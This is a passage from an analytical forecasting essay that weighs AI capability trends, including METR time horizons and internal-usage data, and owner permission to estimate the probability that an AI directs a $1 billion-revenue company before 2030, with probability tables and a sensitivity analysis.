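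Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario, pushed back their forecast dates for AGI during 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10%. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

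Each doubling may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Whether the progress carries over to management

A computer can check most of METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to work that is harder to check.

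METR's November update included some of that harder work. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is much like running a company, but a chief executive also has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing.

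Some evidence suggests the trend extends beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in areas such as self-driving and general computer use, but from very different starting points. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its time estimates are for someone new to the project. An AI would have to obtain information that an experienced executive already has, such as which supplier always delivers late.

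*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, Naam estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. When he compares the same models, the gap shrinks to 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would be only 18 months behind if it improved at METR's pace. Naam thinks it is improving much more slowly. He considers the objections that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Still, his figures are a good reason not to expect an AI in 2029 to do years of a manager's work unaided.

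#### Learning from slow results

Business results arrive slowly and depend heavily on luck. Suppose a better chief executive raises annual profit by 5%, while profit varies by 30% from year to year for other reasons. Averaging over *n* years reduces the random error to 30%/√*n*, so it would take 144 years for the improvement to be twice as large as the error. A developer could pool results from many companies, but it would first need many companies willing to let an AI run them.

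FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* used AI forecasts to estimate whether dismissing a company's chief executive would raise its earnings per share three years later. The predicted differences were consistently small compared with the uncertainty. This makes it hard to train an AI to be an excellent chief executive. It also means a board would struggle to tell an average AI from an average human, so an AI might not have to be exceptional to keep the job.

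AI models can improve at judgement even when feedback is slow. Forecasting questions can take months to resolve, yet Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 leading models were approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd, though they were still far below the best professionals. Specialised harnesses improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

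Many expensive business decisions also produce results quickly. At the imaginary furniture retailer, the stock budget, price cuts and advertising accounted for $270 million of the $500 million at stake, or 54%. An AI could learn from the results of those decisions within a season. If it controlled only those decisions, the retailer would barely reach level B, even if humans chose the acquisitions and executives. So an AI could count as running a company under the money-weighted test before it was good at the hardest parts of the job.

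### Why it could happen before 2030

The answer could be yes even if AI fails at most companies. Thousands of companies already have $1 billion in revenue, US and British law leave room for an AI to direct a company, and only one owner has to put an AI in charge for a full financial year. Models have also improved faster than many experts expected, so by 2028 an owner could be choosing between a human and an AI that had already outperformed the company's managers at pricing and inventory decisions.

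Experienced managers could also correct many of the AI's practical mistakes, and it would inherit existing customers, while most of the agents running online businesses failed to find customers.

The best counterargument is that boards and owners take longer than 3.6 months to change their habits. The AI has to be in charge by about the start of 2029, so a model released in late 2028 would come too late for most boards and owners.

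### Why it probably won't

Agents have not yet shown that they can run even a small business reliably. All 15 of Andon Labs' online businesses lost money, and the humans who own Skyfall AI's more promising businesses still make the critical decisions. For an agent to direct a company with $1 billion in revenue, agents would have to become far more capable and far more trusted within about two years.

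Directors also risk a lot by putting an AI in charge, and they would gain little because they can get most of the benefit from an AI that only advises. Even if an AI did quietly come to run a company, outsiders might never see proof.

These are strong reasons to doubt any particular company, but some owners don't have a board to persuade. An owner who wanted to be first would also publish the records to prove it. Human executives may keep the power to make the final decision but no longer use it. An agent's results from three days of looking for new customers are a poor guide to how it would manage a retailer with 200 shops and ten years of sales data.

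### Multiplying the chances

A rough estimate of each route's probability can start with four questions. Will AI be able to make a chief executive's decisions in time? Will an owner and the law allow it to? Will revenue reach $1 billion in a qualifying year? Will outsiders be able to confirm what happened by the end of 2030? The percentages below are judgements, not measurements, and each assumes that the answers to the earlier questions were yes, so multiplying a route's four percentages gives its overall probability.

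| Level and route | AI is able | Owners and law allow it | Revenue in time | Outsiders can confirm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new firm | 100% | 50% | 2% | 95% | 1.0% |
| A, handover | 100% | 35% | 90% | 95% | 29.9% |
| A, many small firms | 100% | 30% | 1% | 95% | 0.3% |
| B, new firm | 40% | 80% | 2% | 70% | 0.4% |
| B, handover | 60% | 20% | 90% | 35% | 3.8% |
| B, many small firms | 40% | 50% | 1% | 60% | 0.1% |
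| C, new firm | 25% | 40% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| C, handover | 45% | 2% | 90% | 40% | 0.3% |
| C, many small firms | 25% | 30% | 1% | 50% | 0.04% |

If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the results for the three routes at one level, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

| Level | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A: an AI holds the title | 31% | 10% to 60% |
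| B or higher: an AI makes most executive decisions | 4% | 1% to 12% |
| C: humans do only what the law requires | 0.4% | Under 0.1% to 2% |

The forecast is about 4%, the level B figure, which already includes any company at level C. The formula treats the three routes as independent, although they all depend on better AI. This has little effect on the total because nearly all of it comes from the handover route.

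#### Where the inputs come from

At level B, the 60% for ability is the chance that by January 2029 an AI could make most of a large company's executive decisions without clearly harming it. METR's trend would justify a higher number, while Naam's data and the weak results on judgement would justify a lower one. The figure is only 40% for a new firm because its AI would need this ability by about the end of 2027 to give the firm time to grow.

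The 20% for permission is the chance that at least one large company gives an able AI that much control in time. If each of the 8,700 groups in the OECD's data had the same independent chance of doing so, that chance would be about 1 in 39,000. Such a low figure seems reasonable because few boards have any reason to go first.

Outsiders can confirm that an AI runs a company much more easily if the company appointed it openly. If a quarter of handovers are open, and outsiders can confirm 90% of those but only one in six of the quiet ones, they can confirm 35% overall. The confirmation rate for new firms is set higher because their founders would probably want the publicity. But their chance of reaching $1 billion in revenue before 2030 is estimated at no more than 2%, because very few companies of any kind have grown that fast.

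Level A requires no ability from the AI, so the main uncertainty is whether a large enough company will want the publicity. NetDragon, with revenue of about $1 billion, gave an AI the title of chief executive at a subsidiary in 2022. One such case in a little over four years suggests about a 39% chance of another before January 2029. The table uses 35% because NetDragon's AI never clearly led the whole group. Level C is so unlikely because hardly any owner of a billion-dollar business would agree never to intervene.

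#### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much the level B handover route depends on each.

| Input | Low and high values | Result for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and law allow it | 8% to 40% | 1.5% to 7.6% |
| Outsiders can confirm | 20% to 60% | 2.2% to 6.5% |
| AI is able | 35% to 80% | 2.2% to 5.0% |
| Revenue in time | 85% to 95% | 3.6% to 4.0% |

Owners' willingness has the largest effect on the result. The route has a 0.5% chance with all four inputs at their low values and an 18% chance with all four at their high values. The plausible range for level B is narrower because all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

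The combined level B estimate rises from about 4% to about 12% if outside confirmation is not required. An AI-run company with $1 billion in revenue is therefore nearly three times as likely to exist before 2030 as to be confirmed in time for the forecast to resolve as yes.

A public commitment would change the estimate far more than another benchmark record. If a company with well over $1 billion in sales announced in late 2028 that an AI would direct it throughout 2029, and let an auditor see the decision logs, permission would be close to certain and the chance of confirmation might be 90%. With the other inputs unchanged, that company alone would have about a 49% chance of qualifying.
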